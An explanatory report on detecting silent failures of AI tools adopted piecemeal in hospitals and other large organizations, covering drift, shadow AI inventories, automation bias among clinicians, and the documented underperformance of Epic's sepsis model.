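# Who notices when an AI tool adopted team by team fails inside a large organization

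## How AI tools enter a large organization and what it takes to notice a failure

In piecemeal deployment, separate teams adopt AI tools at different times, and no single body decides on or records all of them. A hospital, bank or government agency rarely acquires AI as one system. One department buys a scoring program, another builds a small model, and an employee elsewhere opens a chatbot in a browser. Medicine is useful for studying this pattern because hospitals have long recorded harm. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes AI as entering clinics in a fragmented way, and cites at least 377 US health systems and providers that had piloted or adopted 70 generative AI tools from 49 companies by May 2025.

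A predictive model takes data about a case and returns a number, such as the risk that a patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A generative model returns text, such as a draft discharge letter, and an AI agent carries out actions in other software. Any of these tools can pass its tests before launch and still fail in use, because those tests mostly take place under controlled conditions, which is why the tools need monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines monitoring broadly as any type of measurement of a system that is in at least partial working operation.

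### Three routes into one organization

Consider Eastmere, an invented hospital group with twenty departments, a central IT office and one shared electronic health record.

Eastmere's IT office buys a sepsis score and switches it on in twelve departments. In the emergency department, a high score pages a nurse. On the surgical wards, the score is a column that doctors read on the morning round. The cancer ward has muted the alert because its patients set it off all day. The same fault would show up as missing pages in the emergency department and a slightly odd column on the surgical wards, and it would not show up at all on the cancer ward. *AI Monitoring*, a guide from the nonprofit Institute for Healthcare Improvement, lists such differences among the things that tend to come to light only when an organization tracks how staff use a tool.

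Other tools belong to one team. Eastmere's radiology department has bought a program that moves urgent scans to the top of the queue, and an analyst in the billing office has built a model that predicts which claims an insurer will refuse. Klotz, Kopper and colleagues (2019), in *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT*, call such systems business-managed IT because a business unit runs them openly, either in alignment with the IT organization or sharing responsibility with it. The owning team may know its tool very well while the other nineteen departments have never heard of it.

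AI can also enter a hospital without a new purchase, when a vendor adds an AI feature to payroll or personnel software that the hospital already has under contract. DHInsights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026), a trade report on a meeting of hospital technology leaders, describes intake committees that examine each new clinical tool but do not see when these features go live. The vendor then updates the features on its own schedule.

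The remaining route is use without approval. A doctor at Eastmere pastes notes into a free chatbot on a personal phone to write a referral letter faster. This is shadow IT, software that staff use for work without the approval or knowledge of the central IT function, known as shadow AI when the software is AI. Rao and colleagues note that staff may still turn to personal accounts for some queries even when they have access to authorized tools. Unlike the other routes, this one is covert, and Klotz and colleagues point out that this prevents anyone from applying a set of governance methods that exists for business-managed IT. Eastmere's IT office, which can ask radiology for accuracy figures every quarter, has no one to ask about the chatbot.

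### Kinds of failure

Some failures are abrupt and visible, as when the score column goes blank or the letter-writing program returns an error. Everyone who uses the tool sees the problem quickly and has little doubt about where it lies, so team-by-team adoption does the least damage in these cases.

Someone who knows a case can catch a tool's wrong answer, but one error does not show that the tool has got worse. For example, the sepsis score might rate a patient as low risk at noon, and by evening the patient is in intensive care. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) borrows a distinction from industrial quality control. Common-cause variation is the error expected from a tool working as specified, and special-cause variation comes from an unexpected change in the system. In the paper's example, a manufacturer specifies that an algorithm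 will predict blood pressure to within 5 mmHg 95% of the time. One prediction in twenty may therefore miss by more than that without anything having changed.

In a silent failure, the tool keeps producing plausible output, so nothing visibly breaks. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) describes predictions that continue to appear even though inputs and outputs no longer match their clinical meaning. The underlying change may be gradual or sudden, and even a fault that begins overnight can stay hidden from users for a year.

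People on the spot miss such a failure because they see too few cases. Suppose the sepsis score used to miss 10 of every 100 septic patients and now misses 20. A ward with two septic patients a month would go from one miss about every five months to one about every ten weeks. Each miss looks like the earlier ones, so no nurse or doctor could be expected to notice the difference. This is why Feng and colleagues say that finding a sustained shift typically takes a stream of observations rather than the inspection of each case by itself.

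Some silent failures have no starting date because the tool suited the department badly from its first day. IHI describes a model that predicted which heart failure patients would return to hospital. It passed the usual test, the area under the curve, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, but most of its high-risk flags were wrong. Staff who get ten such alerts and see one or two come true soon stop reading them, which leaves them poorly placed to notice if the model gets worse.

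### Drift and outcome labels

Drift is a change in a tool's performance after deployment caused by changes in the data, the patients or customers, or the way people work. It can happen even if the tool itself has not changed since purchase. In *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lists clinical practice, patient demographics, data inputs and health care infrastructure among the sources of change.

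Statisticians sort the possibilities by what has changed. *X* stands for the inputs to a model (age, pulse, laboratory values) and *Y* for the outcome it predicts (sepsis or no sepsis). The distribution of *X* can change, as when Eastmere begins to take patients from several nursing homes and the average age rises. The distribution of *Y* can change, as when an outbreak makes sepsis more common. The relation between them can also change, so that the same *X* implies a different probability of *Y*. Feng and colleagues give the example of a hospital that adopts new guidelines for treating low blood pressure, after which a patient's medication history no longer predicts later blood pressure in the same way.

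*Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), a handbook chapter on AI in academic medical centers, calls a change in the inputs covariate drift and a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes concept drift. It also describes data pipeline failures, in which someone reconfigures the health record or changes a coding practice and the model receives different inputs even though the patients are the same. Kopanitsa uses the term workflow-induced drift for changes that come from documentation, system settings and the timing of data. This kind of drift is the most relevant to piecemeal deployment because workflows are largely local. If one ward redesigns its admission form, the sepsis score may drift only on that ward.

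The FDA and others also use "drift" to mean a change in the data, whether or not performance suffers. For example, a hospital's patients can grow older without the tool losing accuracy. An analyst can see a change in the inputs at once, but needs to know the right answers to confirm a loss of accuracy.

Those right answers are called outcome labels. They are the true outcomes, learned later, against which someone checks predictions, such as whether a patient developed sepsis. Labels arrive late. If a model predicts return to hospital within thirty days, nobody can mark a prediction of "no return" as correct until the thirty days are over, and for outcomes such as a second cancer the wait may be years. Rao and colleagues quote *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025), which describes labels as "often delayed,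 costly, or entirely unavailable".

The tool can also make the labels used to evaluate it unreliable. If a high sepsis score leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient stays well, the correct warning looks like a false alarm in the data. Generated text is hard to evaluate for a different reason. A discharge letter has no single true version, so a reviewer without a trusted reference may have no firm basis for calling a draft right or wrong.

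Detection delay is the time between the start of a failure and someone recognizing it. A method that depends on labels can't detect a failure until enough labels arrive. Suppose an Eastmere department uses the thirty-day model on 20 patients a month, and an analyst wants 60 labeled cases from after a suspected change before drawing a conclusion. The department needs three months to produce the predictions and one more for the last labels to arrive, so the delay is about four months even if the analyst looks on the first possible day. Requiring fewer cases would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms.

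### The steps from failure to containment

Recognizing a failure does not end it. Suppose Eastmere's laboratory updates its software one weekend, and results for lactate, a blood test that doctors use in assessing sepsis, begin arriving under a new code. The sepsis program finds nothing under the old code and uses a normal value instead. Scores for some very sick patients fall, but every screen still shows a score. Containing the failure, which means ending it everywhere it occurs, normally takes seven steps.

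1. Someone knows that the tool is in use. Medicine has no standard way to record how, when, by whom and for whom staff use a model, as Noori and colleagues observe; the log they propose would store the model version, user, patient, inputs and outputs of each use, with the outcome added once known. If twenty departments keep twenty separate lists, or none, nobody can say where the sepsis score influences care.

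2. Someone sees something wrong. This takes a sense of what normal looks like, from experience or from figures. Each department sees only its own few late diagnoses, which are hard to tell from bad luck.

3. Someone suspects the tool. A late diagnosis has many possible causes, including an unusual patient or a short-staffed shift, and *Evaluation and Monitoring* warns that a pipeline fault does not look like a model failure from the outside. At Eastmere the laboratory staff know about the new code but not about the score that depends on it, and the ward staff know about the score but not the code.

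4. Someone files an incident report, a record of harm, an error or a near miss. Participants in the NIST workshops were unsure where to report odd model behavior as opposed to a security flaw. One ward may write to the patient safety office while another phones the IT help desk, and the doctor with the unapproved chatbot has a reason to tell nobody.

5. Someone connects the reports. A single report of a low score is an anecdote, and several from the same week point to a common cause. Reports in separate systems, one under "delayed treatment" and another under "laboratory problem", may never come before the same reader.

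6. Someone with authority acts, by repairing the input, switching off the score or telling staff to disregard it. "If anything is found, who can act on it?" asked one participant quoted by Rao and colleagues. The ward that finds the fault may control neither the vendor contract nor the laboratory feed.

7. Someone warns the other users, who may need to look again at patients with falsely low scores as well as stop relying on new ones. Without a list of users, the warning reaches only the departments that the sender happens to think of.

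Real cases need not follow this order. An analyst watching the inputs might suspect the tool before any patient is harmed, and a notice from the vendor could take Eastmere straight to the sixth step. The number of steps still matters, because if each worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, all seven would work slightly less than half the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). That estimate may be too high, because a missing inventory weakens several steps at once, or too low, because a step that fails one week may succeed the next. A failed step therefore usually delays discovery rather than preventing it.

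### Detection, reporting and accountability

These steps involve detection, reporting and accountability, and an organization can have any one of them without the others. The World Health Organization (WHO) guidance on patient safety reporting defines detection as an action or circumstance that results in the discovery of an incident. Reporting means telling someone else about the discovery. Accountability determines who must answer for the tool's performance and for what happens once a problem is found. Nurses who have learned to ignore a bad alert have, in a sense, detected a failure without reporting it. A department head listed beside a tool in a register is accountable for it but may never have looked at its results.

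Accountability is especially hard to assign when adoption is piecemeal. *From scanner to scalpel*, an article on AI in radiology and image-guided neurosurgery, notes that clinicians, institutions, vendors and developers may share responsibility for an error. At Eastmere, the laboratory changed the code, the vendor chose to fill gaps with normal values, the IT office bought the score and the wards acted on it, so each could reasonably blame another.

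If an organization uses incident reports to find out who was at fault, staff may come to expect blame and become less willing to file them. WHO lists public accountability among the functions of a reporting system, alongside learning and raising the alarm, and cautions that these functions are not always compatible.

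## Finding out which AI tools are in use

An inventory is a maintained list of the AI tools in use, with their versions, users and owners. Central monitoring depends on something like it. To check the sepsis score at Eastmere, an analyst has to know which predictions to collect, which patients' outcomes to compare them with, and whom to call if the numbers look bad. The analyst can do none of this for a tool that is not on the list.

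### Why teams go around the IT department

Researchers were studying why business units adopt their own IT long before chatbots. Klotz and colleagues reviewed 107 works on shadow IT and business-managed IT from 2000 to 2018. The two most common explanations, each appearing in 41% of the works, are that the IT organization does not understand what business units need and that the official systems fall short. Ambitious employees and the example of their colleagues appear in 30%, and slow IT departments in 21%. These are percentages of publications, so they don't measure how common each cause is in practice. *Shadow IT*, a second systematic review, by Raković, Sakal and colleagues, adds that staff mostly use such tools for non-routine problems that the mandated system has no function for.

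The teams gain productivity, new ideas and flexibility. In one case in the review by Klotz and colleagues, employees built their own web platform for drawings, scheduling and cost calculations because sales staff and engineers needed it to manage orders. The drawbacks include weaker security, inconsistent data and duplicated work. A less commonly discussed problem may matter more for noticing failures, because often only one or a few employees run the tool, with little documentation. If the billing analyst leaves Eastmere, the model may keep scoring claims when nobody remembers how accurate it used to be.

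Many of these employees are not hiding anything on purpose. Klotz and colleagues cite a finding by Dittes and colleagues that 80% of employees who violate IT standards do not know they are violating them.

### How common unapproved AI use is

*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, is the widest survey, covering more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Of those who used AI at work, 70% used free, publicly available tools and 42% used tools from their employer (respondents could choose both). Some employers allow free tools, so the 70% figure doesn't measure unapproved use. In answer to more direct questions about conduct, 44% said they had used AI in ways that broke their organization's policies, 56% had used it without knowing whether they were allowed to, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. These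 three figures include everyone who gave an answer other than "never". The 44% who had broken policy is made up of 13% who answered "rarely" and 31% who gave a more frequent answer.

It can be hard to say whether a tool is "unapproved" when nobody is in charge of approving tools. In the same survey, 34% of employees said their organization had a policy guiding the use of generative AI, 6% said it had a ban, 41% said it had neither, and 19% did not know.

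Blease, Hagström and colleagues surveyed 1,005 UK family doctors in January 2025 for *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (2025). A quarter used generative AI in clinical practice, up from a fifth a year earlier, and 71% of those users had used ChatGPT. Only 11% of all respondents said their employer had encouraged such tools, and 3% said their employer had prohibited them.

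The tools differ from place to place. In August 2025, Bagla, Hanna and colleagues sent a survey to all 70 clinicians on the general medicine service of a large US teaching hospital (*Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, 2026). Of the 54 who replied, 36 used AI in their clinical work, although the hospital had not endorsed any tool for it. Twenty-eight of them used OpenEvidence, a free service that answers medical questions from published literature, and four used ChatGPT. An IT office that searched only for ChatGPT would have missed 32 of the 36. Both surveys are more than a year old, and use has probably grown since.

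Companies that sell security products also run surveys, with widely differing results. 1Password, which makes a password manager, surveyed 5,200 knowledge workers in 2025 and found that 27% had used unapproved AI tools, according to Particle.news' *Shadow AI Becomes Second-Largest Shadow IT Risk at Work, New Report Finds*. In an August 2025 survey by the security news site Cybernews, 59% of 1,003 employed US adults said they used AI tools for work that their employer had not approved, MarketingProfs reported. In UpGuard's *The State of Shadow AI*, 81% of 1,000 employees and 88% of 500 security leaders reported using unapproved tools. The employee figures range from 27% to 81%, so none of them can serve as an estimate for a particular organization.

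### Hidden from IT, open to the team

In the Cybernews survey, 57% of the people who used unapproved tools said their direct manager knew about it and supported it, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*. A team can therefore use a tool openly without the IT office knowing about it.

Suppose the head of one Eastmere clinic knows that four doctors write their letters with a chatbot, has read some of the letters and likes them. If the chatbot starts leaving out drug doses, the head may well hear about it the same day. But neither the head nor the IT office knows that two other clinics use the same chatbot.

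The 57% may be too high, because it comes from employees, and someone who is breaking a rule has an obvious reason to say that the boss agreed. However, 93% of the executives and senior managers in the survey said that they used unapproved tools themselves, so it is easy to believe that they tolerate it in others. In a 2026 survey of office workers by PagerDuty, a company that sells software for managing IT incidents, a third of those who used AI for work said they would deliberately not tell a manager, as Lee reported in DigitalToday. Team managers are still a reasonable starting point for an organization that wants a list of tools, because they can often name a tool without any individual having to admit to using it.

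### Ways of looking

The search usually starts with the network log, a record of the outside addresses that the organization's computers contact. An analyst compares these with a list of known AI services and traces each match to a device or a person. A phone on mobile data leaves nothing in the log. Canale and Soulis (2026) built a program for finding unapproved AI on company laptops, and *Detecting Shadow AI*, their paper, describes other gaps. The traffic is encrypted, and AI services often share addresses with unrelated ones, so an analyst may not be able to tell what a connection was for or which program opened it. The log also misses laptops outside the corporate network, and a model that runs on the laptop itself sends no outside traffic.

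An address correctly matched to an AI tool doesn't by itself show whether a doctor used the hospital's account or a personal one. The security company Netskope found that 47% of employees who used generative AI platforms did so through personal accounts, according to TechCentral.ie's *Risky shadow AI use remains widespread* (2026).

Scanning the computers themselves solves the problem of laptops used at home. It finds installed products, but Canale and Soulis point out that a script of a few dozen lines has no installer, and Eastmere's billing model may be little more than that. Canale and Soulis's own program checks what is running at the moment of the scan. In a small test on one workstation, it caught a tool that ran on and off in about one scan out of three. It deliberately ignores browsers because, they reason, web filters already cover them. The program and the filters could therefore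 both miss a chatbot used in a browser on a home connection.

Finance staff can search invoices, expense claims and contracts for the names of AI vendors. This works for the radiology program, which cost money and needed a signature, but free tools leave no invoice. Fortune (2025) reported on a study by MIT's Project NANDA in which some workers at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for daily tasks, while only 40% of companies had an official subscription. If those numbers are roughly right, a search of purchasing records would find nothing at many companies where people use chatbots every day.

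Administrators can also find AI tools by checking account permissions. When an employee connects an outside service, such as a meeting transcriber, to a work account, the service typically requests access to email, calendar or files. The account management system records each grant, and an administrator can list them with names and dates. The list will not include services that staff join with a private email address, or text that they copy and paste. An AI agent may also act with its user's permissions, which makes its activity hard to tell from the user's.

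Instead of searching for traces, an organization can use self-registration, where each team enters its own tools in a central form. Tool owners can supply information that logs don't contain, such as which decisions depend on the tool and who checks it. But they have to know the rule, think of the tool as AI, and remember to update the entry when the vendor changes the version. Klotz and colleagues suggest that staff may come forward on their own if the IT organization offers support for such tools. They also list help desk requests as a source, since people sometimes ask IT to fix software it didn't know about.

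Staff surveys can find AI use that logs miss. Petersson, Irgang and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, came across unapproved use by accident. In the winter of 2023–24 they asked 357 Swedish doctors who used AI in their work open questions about it. Some said they used it for a second opinion on rare cases or for help with writing to patients. The tools were mainly ChatGPT and similar products, used on personal accounts and private devices, where a hospital's logs would not have picked them up. Anonymity probably made the doctors more candid, but it also meant that nobody could compile a list of users from their answers. Because everyone in the sample already used AI, the study can't show how common the practice was.

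An AI feature inside approved software may be the hardest to find. When Eastmere's payroll vendor adds one in an update, the contract stays the same, the network traffic still goes to the same company, and staff may not realize that the new button uses AI. Someone has to read the vendor's release notes, or the contract has to require the vendor to announce such features.

For four of Eastmere's tools, the results might look like this:

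| Method | Radiology program | Billing model built in-house | AI feature in payroll software | Chatbot on a private phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network logs | If it uses an outside server | No | No | No |
| Scan of computers | If installed on them | Perhaps | No | No |
| Invoices and contracts | Yes | No | The contract, not the feature | No |
| Account permissions | Perhaps | No | No | No |
| Self-registration | Likely | If the analyst knows the rule | If someone notices it | Unlikely |
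| Staff survey | Likely | Likely | If staff recognize it as AI | Perhaps, but without a name |

Organizations that search tend to find more apps than they expected. Nakash (2026), in *71% of employees use AI tools IT doesn't know about*, says Wellstar Health System expected "several hundred apps" and found more than 1,100, apparently counting apps of every kind. Nakash co-founded Reco, which sells the search. In later Reco data, reported in SC Media's *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight*, 79% of ordinary cloud applications were classed as authorized and 80% of AI tools as ungoverned. The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the AI group includes browser extensions and small connector programs, which may never go through an approval process.

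### The 403-day figure

Reco is also the source of a widely cited median of 403 days, or "over 400", that originally had nothing to do with detection. It is now given as the time unauthorized AI tools run before anyone detects them, including on Reco's own website in *What AI Tools Are Your Employees Using Without IT Approval?* (Nakash, 2026).

*Popular Doesn't Mean Secure* (Barak, 2025), also written for Reco, explains that the company examined how long its customers' employees kept using particular apps. Median use lasted about 403 days for CreativeX and 401 days for System.com. Pragmatic Coders' *Shadow AI puts your company at risk*, which cites the relevant page of Reco's report, ties the number to the same two apps. The median for a third app, Blip, was 203 days. The 403-day figure therefore describes one app among one vendor's customers.

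Reco's press release for the report, Bailiff-Gush (2025), *New Study Reveals 400+ Days of Hidden AI Tool Usage Across Enterprises*, already reads "Shadow AI persistence averages 400+ days", as if this applied to unapproved tools in general. By May 2026, persistence was being described as time before discovery.

Measuring how long an AI tool stays hidden requires the date it came into use and the date the organization learned of it. Duration of use is not a reliable estimate. An app might run for 403 days with the IT office aware of it from the second week, while an app that a team dropped after a month would count as a short case even if IT never found it.

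### Should organizations ban unapproved tools?

The case for a ban is strongest where a single use can do lasting damage. Canale and Soulis recount that Samsung banned generative AI tools for its staff in 2023 after employees uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. Klotz and colleagues doubt that complete bans are generally reasonable, because bans sacrifice the tools' benefits and discourage staff, but they make an exception for critical processes and highly regulated businesses. Petersson and colleagues explain that a European hospital's approval would not make it lawful to use ChatGPT for diagnosis or treatment, because software for those purposes must pass a conformity assessment as a medical device, which ChatGPT has not done.

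An imperfect ban can still be worthwhile. If it halved the number of doctors who ask a chatbot for diagnoses, fewer patients would be exposed to the chatbot's errors, although the remaining users might become harder to find.

Opponents of bans reply that staff keep using the tools and stop talking about it. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, the share of employees who broke policy was 67% where the organization had banned generative AI, 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. Breaking policy included uploading company information to public tools. The survey is weaker evidence than it looks because it put the question only to people who used AI, so the 67% leaves out employees who had given it up because of a ban. Where AI is banned, any use of it also counts as breaking policy. Some employers may have imposed a ban because staff were already uploading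 confidential files.

Similarly, Blease and colleagues found that UK family doctors whose employer had prohibited generative AI were more likely to use it. But only 35 doctors were in this group, and use was also higher among doctors whose employer had encouraged it. One possible explanation is that people who use these tools are more likely to know their employer's position on them.

The vendors' evidence is also flawed. UpGuard reports that 45% of workers find ways around blocked applications. Nakash argues that blocking ChatGPT scattered employees across dozens of lesser-known tools, which would make an inventory harder to compile, but offers no figures from before and after a block. OpenAI's services still made up 53% of the unapproved use that Reco recorded. TechRadar reported that in the PagerDuty survey, two in three office workers had used AI they knew company policy did not permit,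 and 48% had faced formal consequences, so employers evidently do find some of this use.

There is good reason to think that bans leave a fair amount of AI use in place, but much less evidence that they lead employees to hide it more. Anonymous surveys of the same workforce before and after a ban would help settle this.

An alternative is to provide an approved tool that staff want, but this is hard. In the Cybernews survey, about half of employees had approved AI tools, and only a third of those said the tools fully met their needs. Even a better tool may not be enough. Klotz and colleagues cite experiments by Haag and colleagues in which people who used a shadow system found the official one just as useful as non-users did. Rader and Brownstein (2026), in *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility*, attribute the problem partly to speed, since physicians adopt generative AI faster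 than health systems can evaluate it. They want hospitals to decide faster and to involve the people affected. Quick decisions would at least give teams a reason to ask before they start using a tool, and each request would put the tool on the list.

### Inventories in government

US federal agencies must compile an inventory of their AI every year, so their record gives some idea of how well a formal requirement works. The early inventories were poor. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the inventories of 20 agencies for fiscal year 2022. Five had comprehensive information about every entry. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data, such as entries that didn't indicate whether a project was in development or already in use. Two inventories included things the agencies later decided were not AI.

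Some agencies did not publish a list. The Small Business Administration missed every year from 2021 through 2024 and released its first public inventory, with seven entries, in March 2026, according to MeriTalk.

A published inventory can also be much shorter than the internal one. GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026) reports 126 active AI use cases at the IRS as of June 2025. Of these, 65 were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research and development, so outsiders could see at most 61. The omissions may be justified and need not hamper the IRS's own monitoring, but if the same tool failed at another agency, that agency might not know whom to warn.

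Each federal entry describes a use case, which is an application of AI to a particular business need. Two entries may rely on the same model, and unless someone has recorded which model and version each one uses, a fault in that model will look like two unrelated problems. Agencies also compile the public list only once a year, so it may be many months out of date when a fault appears.

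## Who notices first: staff, researchers and customers

An organization that knows where a tool is in use still needs someone to notice when it fails. The people who work with the output are most likely to notice early, because they see it first and often know the case. How much they can tell from the output depends on the kind of error.

### What a single case can show

A nurse learns little about the sepsis score from one missed patient. With the same miss rates as before, 10% for a working score and 20% for a faulty one, a miss is twice as likely if the score is faulty. If the nurse starts with a 5% suspicion that the score is faulty, one miss doubles the odds from 1:19 to 2:19, which raises the suspicion to about 10%. Three misses in a row would raise it only to about 30%.

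Absurd output is much stronger evidence of a fault. Suppose the column shows a risk of 640%, which a working program might produce once in 10,000 cases and a faulty one once in 50. Seeing it once would raise the same nurse's estimate of the chance that the program is faulty from 5% to about 91%.

Whether an error looks absurd depends on the reader. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, describes a program that changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask from at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. An orthodontist would notice the mistake, but a patient who received the instruction in a letter might follow it.

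### Omissions in generated text

A generated note can include something that nobody said, which researchers call a hallucination, or leave out something that matters. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) measured both in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had GPT-4 write notes from the same 25 transcripts of primary care consultations in each of 18 experiments, mostly with different instructions, which produced 450 notes. Two reviewers from a group of 50 doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript and every sentence of the transcript against the note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected.

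| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 of 12,999 in the notes (1.47%) | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major. But omissions were so much more common that the notes contained over three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations.

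Omissions are probably also harder to catch. A doctor reading a draft can notice a symptom the patient never mentioned, but nothing in the text points to a missing drug allergy. O'Kane and colleagues draw the same conclusion from several simulation studies, since the reader has to recognize what is absent. The reviewers in the GPT-4 study had the transcript beside them, so their counts show how many errors the notes contained, not how many a doctor would find at the end of a busy clinic.

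The rates don't carry over to current products because the model dates from 2023 and the averages mix good instructions with bad ones. The differences between experiments may be more informative. When Asgari and colleagues had the model list the facts before writing the note, which sounds like an improvement, 25 notes contained 25 major hallucinations, compared with 4 in an earlier version, and 47 major omissions, compared with 24. Another version had no major omissions. A vendor could make a change of this size overnight, and the notes might read as smoothly as before.

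### How often people correct the machine

People also have to look for an error to notice it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. Researchers usually measure this bias by giving people wrong advice and counting how often they accept it.

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the replies contained errors, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 did not deal with the errors adequately, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe, so a hospital that asked its staff whether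 the tool was working would have received a reassuring answer.

Training does not seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Its first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. About 70% of participants chose to consult the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

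This trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may come from missing three pieces of good advice rather than believing three pieces of bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study with 223 health professionals that did have a baseline without AI, and wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below it.

Experience helps people notice an AI tool's mistakes, but only to a degree. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The setting was artificial,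 since few hospitals would knowingly keep a tool with that error rate.

The best evidence on work outside medicine comes from an annotation task in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort or when they thought well of AI. A team that chose a tool and likes it may therefore be a poor judge of it.

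Other experiments point to too little trust. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), students at the US Military Academy and members of the public made an identification, saw advice that contradicted it and could then change their answer. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. But someone who distrusts a tool all the time is no better at noticing when it fails. The experiment also left out cases in which a system gives no warning and the user overlooks the problem, as when a sepsis tool fails to raise an alert.

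*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial with real patients, found no sign that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. An analysis could hardly distinguish their notes from those of doctors who had worked without it. This is reassuring about wholesale copying, but the trial can't show how many serious errors the doctors would have caught, because planting such errors in real consultations would be unethical.

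The laboratory experiments probably exaggerate how often errors get through, because no real patient is at risk and the error rates are high. Even so, a doctor's signature on an AI draft is weak evidence that the draft is right.

### The quiet workaround

Staff who do notice that a tool is bad can simply stop relying on it, which is easier than reporting it. A nurse dismisses an alert, or a doctor deletes a drafted reply and writes a new one. This takes seconds and solves the problem for that team, while a report takes longer and may change nothing.

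Anand Habib, a doctor in San Francisco, said Epic's sepsis tool raised alerts two or three times a day for a patient whose lung disease caused breathlessness and a fast heart rate. Each alert left the nurses wondering whether they were failing the patient, he said in a podcast interview quoted in MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021). According to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*, the model sent so many alerts that doctors tuned them out.

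To the IT office, a department that works around a tool looks much like one where the tool works, because it sends no complaints and still counts as a user. If Eastmere's cancer ward has muted the sepsis alert, the next hospital in the group to consider the tool will hear that nobody has reported a problem.

Usage records can reveal some workarounds. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) is based on audit logs for 75 health professionals in New York, who used only 19.4% of the replies AI drafted for them. Use rose from 12% to 20% after the model's instructions were changed, which suggests that the quality of the drafts was part of the problem. Use was also low because the system drafted replies even to messages that nobody answered. A low figure is therefore a reason to ask the team why, especially if other teams use the same tool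 heavily.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented case of a widely used AI tool that performed worse than its buyers had reason to expect is a sepsis score built into Epic Systems' health record software. Epic supplies that software to 56% of US hospitals and health systems, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model calculated the score every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory values and other data, and each hospital chose the score at which staff received an alert. Hospitals had been adopting the model since 2017, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported that by 2021 it had 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals.

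Karandeep Singh, one of the people who tested Epic's sepsis prediction model, worked for one of Epic's customers. He chaired a committee that oversaw machine learning at the University of Michigan's health system, which had a license for the model, and became curious about how little vendors disclosed, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*.

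Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues reviewed the records of 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. They identified sepsis in 2,552 of them, using a definition based on both clinical signs and diagnosis codes. They then looked at the scores from before a clinician had intervened, because a warning is of little use after antibiotics have been given.

University of Michigan researchers published their results for Epic's sepsis model in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021. The area under the curve was 0.63, meaning the model gave a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it 63% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and Epic had reported 76% to 83% in its documents. At the alert level Michigan used, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalizations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients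 had sepsis.

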